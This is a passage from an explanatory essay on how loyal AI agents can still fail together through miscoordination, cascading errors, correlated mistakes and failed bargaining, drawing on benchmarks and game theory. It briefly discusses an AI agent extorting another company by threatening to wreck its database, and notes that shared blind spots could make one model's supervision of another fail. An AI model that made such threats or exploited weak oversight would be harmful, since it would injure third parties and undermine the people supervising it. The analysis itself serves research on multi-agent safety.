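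Agents trained with Other-Play scored only −11 to 62 points with unfamiliar partners in the six kitchens. Agents that avoid arbitrary conventions can also be too cautious and fail to form a useful new convention during play.

Hayler and colleagues found that language models often guessed differently, though they might be expected to do better because they have all read much the same text and could guess what a stranger would find natural. Gemini 3 Pro matched "on" to the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp as a warning of a dog. Alphabetical order doesn't provide a common rule either, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of nine simple tasks, while two much smaller models found the safe strategy in the lamp game.

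Hayler and colleagues then gave both players a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. The rule reduced failures in five of the nine tasks for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok. It is easy to add, but independent developers would have to agree on it.

Newer models do much better. Chirra and colleagues, from the same Oxford research group, asked coding agents to write programs that would play well with strangers. The agents knew the aim but could test their programs only against copies. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 points in the six kitchens when paired with programs from separate runs. In one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, they scored 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in an earlier study.

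When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest score with copies, the more capable models produced programs with a *larger* gap in score between familiar and unfamiliar partners. These models were better at exploiting private conventions, although they had also been better at coordinating with strangers when that was the aim. So capability removes this kind of miscoordination only if developers ask for coordination with strangers, which a developer thinking about one product and one customer may not do.

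### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Companies already use teams of language-model agents, usually for one principal. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of work by seven such systems, which failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Of the failures identified, 44.2% were problems with the system's design, such as unclear roles, and 23.5% were problems with checking the result. The remaining 32.3% were "inter-agent misalignment", which here means that the agents got in each other's way or failed to share what they knew, not that they had the wrong goals. Many of the failures are therefore ordinary bad engineering, and the study used older models.

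Software development gives a clearer comparison, because one agent can do the same work alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other, and they succeed only if both features work after the copies are merged. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent adding both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

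The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. They would agree on who should edit which lines and then write code that made incompatible assumptions. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each. In 42% an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it, in 32% it broke a promise, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed.

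Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training for single users may contribute to the first of these. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code often has to accept its partner's claims without checking them. If they are right, a habit that protects an agent from a dishonest user makes it worse at working with other agents.

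In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published a rerun with GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Two agents as equals** | 329 of 645 | 51% |
| **One agent alone** | 362 of 652 | 56% |
| **A leader and a team member, with shared notes and a task list** | 390 of 636 | 61% |

One agent's lead over two equals had shrunk to five percentage points, and a little organisation put the team ahead. In a smaller comparison, removing the team's shared notes cut its successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. Some equal pairs failed because they cooperated too eagerly. In 32% of all pairs, the agents copied each other's work until they submitted identical code, often with one feature missing.

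Testing an agent alone would not have revealed these failures, although a developer could have found some of them, such as broken promises, by giving it a simulated partner. A company that owns the whole team can reasonably keep the single-agent approach by testing the team as a single system. This works less well when the agents belong to different companies that have had no contact with each other.

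### Cascades and the twenty-four-million-dollar textbook

In a cascade, one agent's action or mistake sets off reactions in others, which may in turn set off more. The Amazon textbook case that Manheim cited is about as simple as a cascade can be. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers asking more than a million dollars each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. About once a day, the first seller's program set its price *a* just below the second seller's price *b*, and the second then set its own price above the first's:

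*a* = 0.9983 × *b*

*b* = 1.270589 × *a*

Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A book that started at $50 would pass $23 million after 55 rounds. The higher price rose from about $2.2 million on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Somebody then noticed, and the first seller's price dropped to about $106.

Both rules made some sense. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract an order, which it would fill by buying the first seller's copy. Some pricing software learns to keep prices high, but neither of these programs was doing that.

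The prices exploded because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one. If the second seller had added less than about 0.17%, the same rules would have driven prices down. Nobody could have worked out the product by studying only one seller and its program. But a careful tester could have noticed that neither program had a maximum price, so part of the failure was visible in each program alone.

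### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash did far more damage. The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September:

1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
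2. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Such programs avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell too.
3. With few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.
4. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the extra volume didn't mean that anyone wanted to keep the contracts. The price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.
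5. The fall spread to individual shares. Many automated traders stopped trading because the prices looked wrong, which left few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent.
6. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. The price of the futures then began to recover, and by about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices.

A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market with orders that were never meant to be filled, though how much this contributed to the crash is disputed. Buyers and sellers also always have opposed interests. But the sequence above doesn't require anyone to intend harm to others.

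The mutual fund should probably have set a price limit on its program's order to sell $4.1 billion. The other programs are harder to fault. A trading firm wants its program to keep its holdings small and to stop when prices look wrong. These precautions protected each firm but did harm when many programs took them at once. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise even when every component works as designed. Examining one principal's dealings with its agent could have revealed the trigger but not the crash. Some writers worry that military systems could similarly set one another off, causing a "flash war".

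Mistakes can also cascade through groups of language-model agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each has a 5% chance of introducing an error, and none checks the previous one's work. The final result is correct only 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of the time, so an error rate that is acceptable for one agent may be too high for a chain of ten. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that feedback between agents can amplify failures that were already possible in each agent.

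### When many agents share a flaw

Agents can also fail together without affecting one another. If a thousand people use the same AI model to prepare their tax returns and it misreads one clause of the law, all their returns contain the same mistake, and a second copy of the model will probably approve it. If a thousand accountants each misread a different clause, their mistakes vary, and colleagues can catch many of them.

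Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this failure looks like success, because several agents check a piece of work and agree that it is correct, just as they would if it were.

Statisticians measure the problem with the correlation between agents' errors, written *ρ*. It is 0 if knowing that one agent is wrong reveals nothing about another, and 1 if the agents are always wrong together. A group of *N* agents is then worth roughly

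*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open-weight model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation was 0.70, which makes the ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents hardly helps, because however large *N* becomes, the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which here is 1.43. The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy did.

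Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI "judges", models that developers use to grade other models' work. The correlation among ten of them averaged 0.21, and it was higher among the most accurate ones, even across companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on judges from seven model families, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last figure below comes from applying the same formula to the average correlation of 0.77 among those three:

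| Source | Agents | Worth in independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents from different model families | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges from 7 families | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models from different companies | 1.2 |

The tasks differ too much to rank, but in every case the group is much less useful than its size suggests. People's forecasting errors are also correlated, though typically only at 0.1 to 0.3.

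*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

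Training models to behave as people want may be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, so anyone testing it alone would have seen only an improvement. The study used open models and questions about common misconceptions, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

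*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges many such measurements. Models can fail the same questions because some questions are harder than others, just as two students who never meet tend to fail the same exam questions. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so they can't tell a hard question from a blind spot that all the models share. When they examined only OpenAI's models, which are probably closely related, the models hardly seemed correlated at all.

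Models may fail together because a question is hard or because they learned from the same text. The difference matters a good deal for deciding whether models have become too alike, but less for deciding whether to trust ten agents that agree, because their agreement on such a question is weak evidence in both cases. The explanation also affects the remedy, since a different set of models would help with a shared blind spot but perhaps not with a question that is hard for everyone.

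Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of a single algorithm by arguing that everybody could use a combination of many different algorithms, which would decide at least as well as the separate ones and often better. This is a good argument against variety for its own sake. But somebody still has to build algorithms that err differently, which the measurements suggest is difficult.

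Testing an agent alone can, at least in principle, reveal its own mistakes, but not whether they are correlated with other agents' mistakes. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, its client has the same grounds for complaint about the other 5% whether or not other people's advisers fail on the same day. Correlated mistakes sometimes also harm people whom none of the agents act for. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%, even though every firm might be happy with its own shortlist.

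### How much better models would help

The best reply to the worry about miscoordination is that the problem should shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, as Hammond and colleagues themselves expect. If agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in with it, since none of them has a reason to lie or to go against the plan. Problems remain when agents have no time to talk, can't share private information, or don't realise that they need to agree on anything.

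The recent evidence mostly supports this reply. The gap between pairs and single agents on CooperBench nearly closed within months, and the newest models can write programs that cooperate with strangers. But Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not be enough, and the rerun partly supports them, since GPT-5.5 agents did better than a single agent only when someone organised them.

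The reply is weaker for cascades. A more intelligent pricing program would surely not have listed a book about flies at $24 million, and a more intelligent selling program might have waited for a better price. But a trading program that was better at predicting the other programs might have sold sooner. The flash crash also left no time for discussion, and many programs made it worse by sensibly protecting their owners. The exchange stopped the fall in the futures market by pausing trading.

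Better communication also does little for agents that share a mistake, because each will find the other's reasoning convincing. Debate still helped somewhat in Begin and colleagues' tests, where groups with nine honest agents and one saboteur reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. More capable models also make fewer mistakes overall, which may well matter more to most users than whether models share the mistakes that remain. But shared mistakes matter a great deal when people rely on one system to catch another's errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. When one model supervises another, shared mistakes could make the supervision fail even if the two never collude.

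## Bargaining breakdown between loyal agents

Agents that share a goal can usually clear up a misunderstanding by talking. Bargaining is harder because both sides want a deal but prefer different terms. Two capable agents that faithfully represent their principals can haggle until they lose a sale that both principals wanted.

A bad deal shifts value from one party to the other, while a failed negotiation loses it for both. Suppose the owner of a flat would sell for anything above £200,000, and a buyer would pay up to £240,000. If their agents settle on £201,000, the owner can complain that her agent bargained badly. Single-agent alignment can easily express this complaint, since she wanted a high price and her agent failed to get one. But the buyer still has the money she missed out on. If the agents fail to agree, the flat stays with someone who values it at £200,000 instead of going to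 someone who values it at £240,000, and £40,000 of possible benefit is lost. Both principals are worse off, though perhaps neither agent made a mistake.

### Private information

The agents might fail because neither knows the other side's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining can entirely cure this. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the various values are for the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. No set of bargaining rules can then meet all of these conditions:

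- Both sides choose the strategies that serve them best.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever the object is worth to them.
- No outsider subsidises the sale.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including one in which a neutral AI mediator questions both sides in confidence. A mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game by asking both sides for their values, working out what each would have done in the game, and announcing the same result. Neither side would have a reason to lie, because the mediator already uses the strategy that side would have chosen for itself. So if honest reports to a mediator can't bring about every worthwhile sale, no other bargaining procedure can either.

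Myerson and Satterthwaite work through the case in which the seller's value *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found an equilibrium of this game:

seller's price = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

buyer's price = (2/3)*v* + 1/12

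The buyer's price reaches the seller's only if *v* is at least 1/4 above *c*.

Suppose a second-hand car is for sale, with 1 standing for £1,000. A seller who values the car at £500 asks for £583, and a buyer who values it at £700 offers £550. They don't trade, although any price between £500 and £700 would have suited both. Both agents are acting sensibly. A loyal agent asks for £583 because, against buyers who bid by this formula, that earns the seller £31 on average, while asking for the car's true value to the seller, £500, earns £23.

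To find the total loss, let *g* be the gain from a sale, *v* − *c*. Small gains are likelier than large ones, with a probability density of 1 − *g*. Perfect bargaining would collect every positive gain, whereas this equilibrium collects only those above 1/4:

available gain = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

collected gain = ∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64

The two sides miss 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, so they lose about 16% of the available gains. In this example, no other rules would do better without a subsidy.

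The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why it takes so much money to make both a buyer and a seller honest. A buyer will reveal his true value only if bluffing would gain him nothing, which in practice means giving him the whole gain from the sale, and the same is true of the seller. On average, the two would therefore have to receive 1/6 + 1/6, but the sales produce only 1/6.

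A broker can make things worse. If it sets the rules of trade to maximise its own profit, it arranges a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. This cuts the total gain to 1/12, half of what was available. A company that ran the only marketplace where AI agents could meet might have a similar incentive.

Private information doesn't always prevent worthwhile sales. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" produces every worthwhile sale. The losses per trader also shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a defender of single-agent alignment could fairly expect private information to do little harm in large markets. But some important negotiations have only two sides, and more intelligent agents wouldn't avoid the losses there, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly.

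### Different ideas of a fair deal

Agents can also fail to agree even when each knows exactly what the other wants. Suppose two delivery firms could save £100,000 a year by sharing a warehouse. Their agents state their demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to no more than £100,000, each firm gets what its agent asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The larger firm's agent thinks the savings should be split in proportion to size, and demands £70,000. The smaller firm's agent thinks they should be split equally, and demands £50,000. The demands add up to £120,000, so the firms keep paying for two warehouses.

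Any two demands that add up to exactly £100,000 form a Nash equilibrium. The agents could have settled on equal shares or on £70,000 and £30,000, but equilibrium alone is no basis for choosing between them.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in agents that learn. In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Three respectable principles of fairness recommend three different outcomes:

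| Principle | What it maximises | Recommendation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The sum of the payoffs | Both choose B | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| **Egalitarian** | The smaller payoff | Both choose S | 2 |
| **Nash** | The product of the payoffs | Toss a shared coin to decide between B and S | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |

Two companies could each reasonably train an agent on a different one of these principles. An inspector who examined one of the agents would find only that it followed a defensible rule, which its principal might well have chosen.

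Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods that encourage cooperation, then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if both agents followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. In a grid game where agents collect coins, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

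The agents did better when they could switch principles. Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a list of acceptable principles and programmed it to choose again from the list if its partner seemed to be following a different principle. Pairs then failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. A developer can make this change alone, during training, because one adaptable agent is enough if its list includes the other's principle.

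But a flexible agent can be exploited. If one agent would accept either B or S and the other insists on S, they end up at S. A principal who expects to meet flexible agents therefore does better by using a stubborn one, but two stubborn agents that insist on different principles get nothing. The experiments also gave every agent full knowledge of the other's payoffs, so real negotiations are probably harder.

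### Why rational states fight

War is an especially destructive kind of bargaining failure. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states with rational, loyal leaders would ever fight, when both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. He set aside wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Those wars are principal-agent failures, which more loyal leaders would prevent.

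Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

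*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Since both sides lose something by fighting, there is always a range of settlements that both prefer to war. This argument assumes that states don't seek risk and that they can divide the prize. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other matters.

Private information can keep two states from seeing that there are splits both would prefer to war. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $100 − $20 = $80, and no split of $100 gives both at least that much. They could try to correct the mistake by comparing their armies, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share, so neither can simply believe the other.

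States can also fail to make peace because they can't commit to keeping it. Suppose the two states are evenly matched today, but one would be certain to win a war next year. Both might prefer a lasting even split to a war now. But next year the stronger state will accept no less than $80, whatever it promised, which leaves at most $20 for the weaker one. The weaker state would rather fight now, while war is worth $30 to it. A comment under the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of Clifton's agenda points out that this can happen even when both sides have complete information and the prize is divisible.

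*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes to states racing to develop superintelligent AI, and finds the second more worrying. A state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful has little reason to trust the rival's promises. This could lead to war even if every AI agent is loyal, and the war could begin before anyone has built superintelligent AI.

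Clifton asks similar questions about AI systems themselves. Two large parts of the agenda concern the credibility of promises and threats and bargaining mechanisms that could keep disputes peaceful. For example, the reason for a preventive war might disappear if an AI agent could hand a decision to a program that others can inspect and nobody can alter.

### Threats and commitment races

Suppose one company's agent could wreck another company's database, which would cost its own company £5,000 and the victim £50,000. The agent demands £30,000 to leave the database alone. Normally the victim could ignore the demand, because the first company would only lose money by carrying out the threat. But if the agent first sets up a program that will wreck the database unless the money arrives, and shows that nobody can stop it, the victim's loyal agent should pay £30,000 to avoid losing £50,000.

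The victim's best defence would have been to bind itself earlier never to pay, because there is no point in threatening an agent that everyone knows will refuse. But if both agents bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, the program wrecks the database and both companies lose, whereas a successful threat would have harmed only one of them.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general danger for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents don't care whether someone created the options they now face by behaving badly in the past. If one agent has bound itself to take £90 of a £100 prize, the other accepts the remaining £10, because £10 is better than nothing. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand.

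Committing to a demand first doesn't help if the other side hasn't seen the commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done the same.

Developers could prevent some of this by training their own agents never to make threats, which is within the scope of single-agent alignment. But other agents could still threaten them, and an agent trained to give in whenever resisting would be worse would be an attractive target. An agent's best response to threats depends on which other agents it encounters.

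### Remedies that principals must adopt in advance

Besides adaptable ideas of fairness, researchers have proposed remedies that use AI agents' unusual ability to reveal and bind their own decision-making. Most of them need both sides to act before the bargaining starts:

| Remedy | What it needs | Who must adopt it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program equilibrium** | Programs that the other side can read and nobody can secretly change | Both principals | Before the agents act |
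| **Conditional disclosure** | Proof of what a deal is worth to each side | Both principals | Before the first offer |
| **Safe Pareto improvement** | Binding instructions to the agents | Usually both principals, sometimes one | Before the agents commit to demands |

Program equilibrium, which Critch and Krueger used to ask what roles people could keep in a machine economy, also offers a way to make promises binding. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the simplest version for the prisoner's dilemma. Each principal tells its agent to cooperate if the other agent's instruction is identical, and to defect otherwise. If both principals do this, both agents cooperate. If one principal changed the instruction to exploit the other, both agents would defect.

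This version fails if the two instructions differ by even a comma, although Critch's programs that search for proofs avoid that problem. A larger difficulty is that bargaining agents must choose among several good deals. One program might offer equal shares to anyone running the same program, while another offers a 70–30 split on similar terms. Both commitments would be reliable, but the programs would still fail to agree. The method also needs programs that people or machines can understand. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a large language model will do by reading its billions of parameters, so the readable part would probably have to be a short conventional program that controls the model's final decision.

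**Conditional disclosure** addresses the problem of private information. Each agent's program offers to prove what a deal is worth to its principal, but only if the other will do the same and will not use the information to demand a larger share. In the flat example, both programs could prove their limits of £200,000 and £240,000 and then settle on the midpoint, £220,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that either side can lie about its value. Without the condition, an agent that revealed its limit first would probably get the worst price its principal could accept.

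Conditional disclosure depends on proof, so it works best for facts that someone else can check. A factory can show audited accounts of its costs, but it is hard to see how a private buyer could prove the most she would pay. Letting the other side inspect her agent's instructions wouldn't prove it, since she could have written a lower figure there to begin with.

A **safe Pareto improvement** leaves the disagreement in place and makes its consequences less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or refrain. By default both commissions also raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a terrible war.

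The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and choose only between demanding and refraining. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash of demands as though it were a war:

| Commissions' choices | Real result with armies | Result the commissions must imagine without armies | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
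| **Only Aliceland demands** | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should choose as they would have chosen with armies. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Every other result is unchanged, so neither country can end up worse off. The parliaments don't need to predict what the commissions will do or agree on who deserves the desert.

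The size of the benefit depends on what the commissions do. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, so both demand it with probability 1/16. Each country's expected payoff with armies is then 0.75. Replacing war with a harmless result adds 4 × 1/16 = 0.25, which raises the expected payoff to 1.

Each parliament's instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives the same one, because if Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could raise an army and invade. The reasoning also assumes that agents avoid options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

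Oesterheld and Conitzer assume throughout that the agents have no interests that conflict with their principals', so their method presupposes single-agent alignment. But it also requires each principal to give its agent an objective that deliberately differs from the principal's own. In the desert example, the commissions must treat a harmless clash as if it were a war, or they would demand the desert every time. A developer that tried to match all of an agent's preferences to its principal's would rule out this remedy.

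One principal can sometimes improve the outcome for both by acting alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and one wastes effort guarding it because the other has an incentive to steal. If the second robot's owner makes it unable to steal, the first no longer has to guard the resource, and both owners benefit. But this might change which joint project the robots choose, so the owner also adjusts the second robot's objective to keep that part of the bargaining the same.

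Something similar might work against threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a "surrogate goal", a new goal that an agent cares about slightly more than its original one. For example, a company might give its agent a strong dislike of seeing a certain worthless painting burned. An extortionist would then threaten the painting instead of the database. The agent would bargain just as hard as before, but the company would lose almost nothing if the threat were carried out. Another proposal is that when negotiations between AI systems fail, the systems simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one.

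It is less clear that agents would choose to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that agents might demand more if they expected failure to do less harm, much as insurance can make people careless. Others would then have good reason to stay out. The parties might also disagree about which safe improvement to use, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, examine when agents would each prefer to take part. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, agents that meet certain conditions can guarantee that none of them does worse than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. One demanding condition is that each agent can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments.

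Another difficulty is that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer might also accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting one, for example by forbidding it to change its values without human approval, if it could not reach a human in an emergency. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects very advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not certain enough to leave this to chance. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements.

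### What happens when AI agents negotiate

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern ordinary buying and selling, where AI agents rarely fail to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about customer demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, before accounting for the cost of delay.

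This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose theorem applies when the two sides can't be sure that any sale is worthwhile. Liang and Xu's agents seem to have always had something to gain from a deal, so they mainly had to settle its terms. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for agents that reasoned perfectly. If each round of delay reduces profit, the extra rounds wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible joint profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test, since software can exchange several offers in seconds. The loss would matter more where goods spoil or prices move during the negotiation.

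The weaker models made a more obvious mistake. In 19.2% of their negotiations, they accepted a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the best ones. A developer could find this fault by testing a single agent, and fix it with a simple program that checks whether each contract makes a profit for the agent's principal.

Some differences between agents are harder to judge in isolation. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received on average 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to the best models from the other companies. A company that used it to sell might be unhappy with that share, but a company that only had copies of it trade with each other would have no reason to care how they split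 the profit.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real principals and real goods. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without further human input. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, two of which randomly gave some employees the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

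The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. What went wrong for Haiku's users can be described in terms of single-agent alignment, but asking those users for their opinions would have been a poor way to detect it.

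In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Instructions may matter more in other settings. Liang and Xu cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations between AI agents, in which the strategies people wrote into the instructions were a central influence on the results. In their own experiment, the level of patience they told each agent to have affected the division of profit far more than the choice of model did. A principal who is in a hurry can tell an agent to act as though it has plenty of time.

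Agents that reach a deal may still miss one that would be better for both, and deal rates don't measure this. For example, if a buyer cares mostly about fast delivery and a seller mostly about price, both would do better with fast delivery at a high price than with a halfway compromise on each. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models bargain over several features of a deal at once. When a model was told the other side's preferences, it understood them early and accurately but didn't reliably do better. It would concede something the other side valued without getting something it valued more in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, and requiring agents to state each exchange explicitly didn't make the agreements more efficient.

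An agent that holds out for more can lose the sale. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which had AI agents bargain over consumer goods, found that sellers faced a trade-off between how often they made a deal and how much profit they made on each. A firm might reasonably choose an agent that loses a few sales to earn more on the rest, but some of those lost sales would have benefited both the firm and the buyers.

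Such losses are hard to count because an outsider must know both sides' limits. Project Deal did not measure the losses directly. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku, but some of the sales that Haiku's users missed may have gone to someone else. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by having each model negotiate with a simulated opponent whose limits and strategy only the testers can see. This design lets testers trace a failure to a particular agent's mistake. The best of the 13 models tested almost always reached a deal but differed in how much they gained from it. The test wouldn't show what happens when two companies' agents meet with incompatible ideas of fairness, because only one of the two negotiators is a model that somebody might deploy.

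## Collusion between pricing agents in markets

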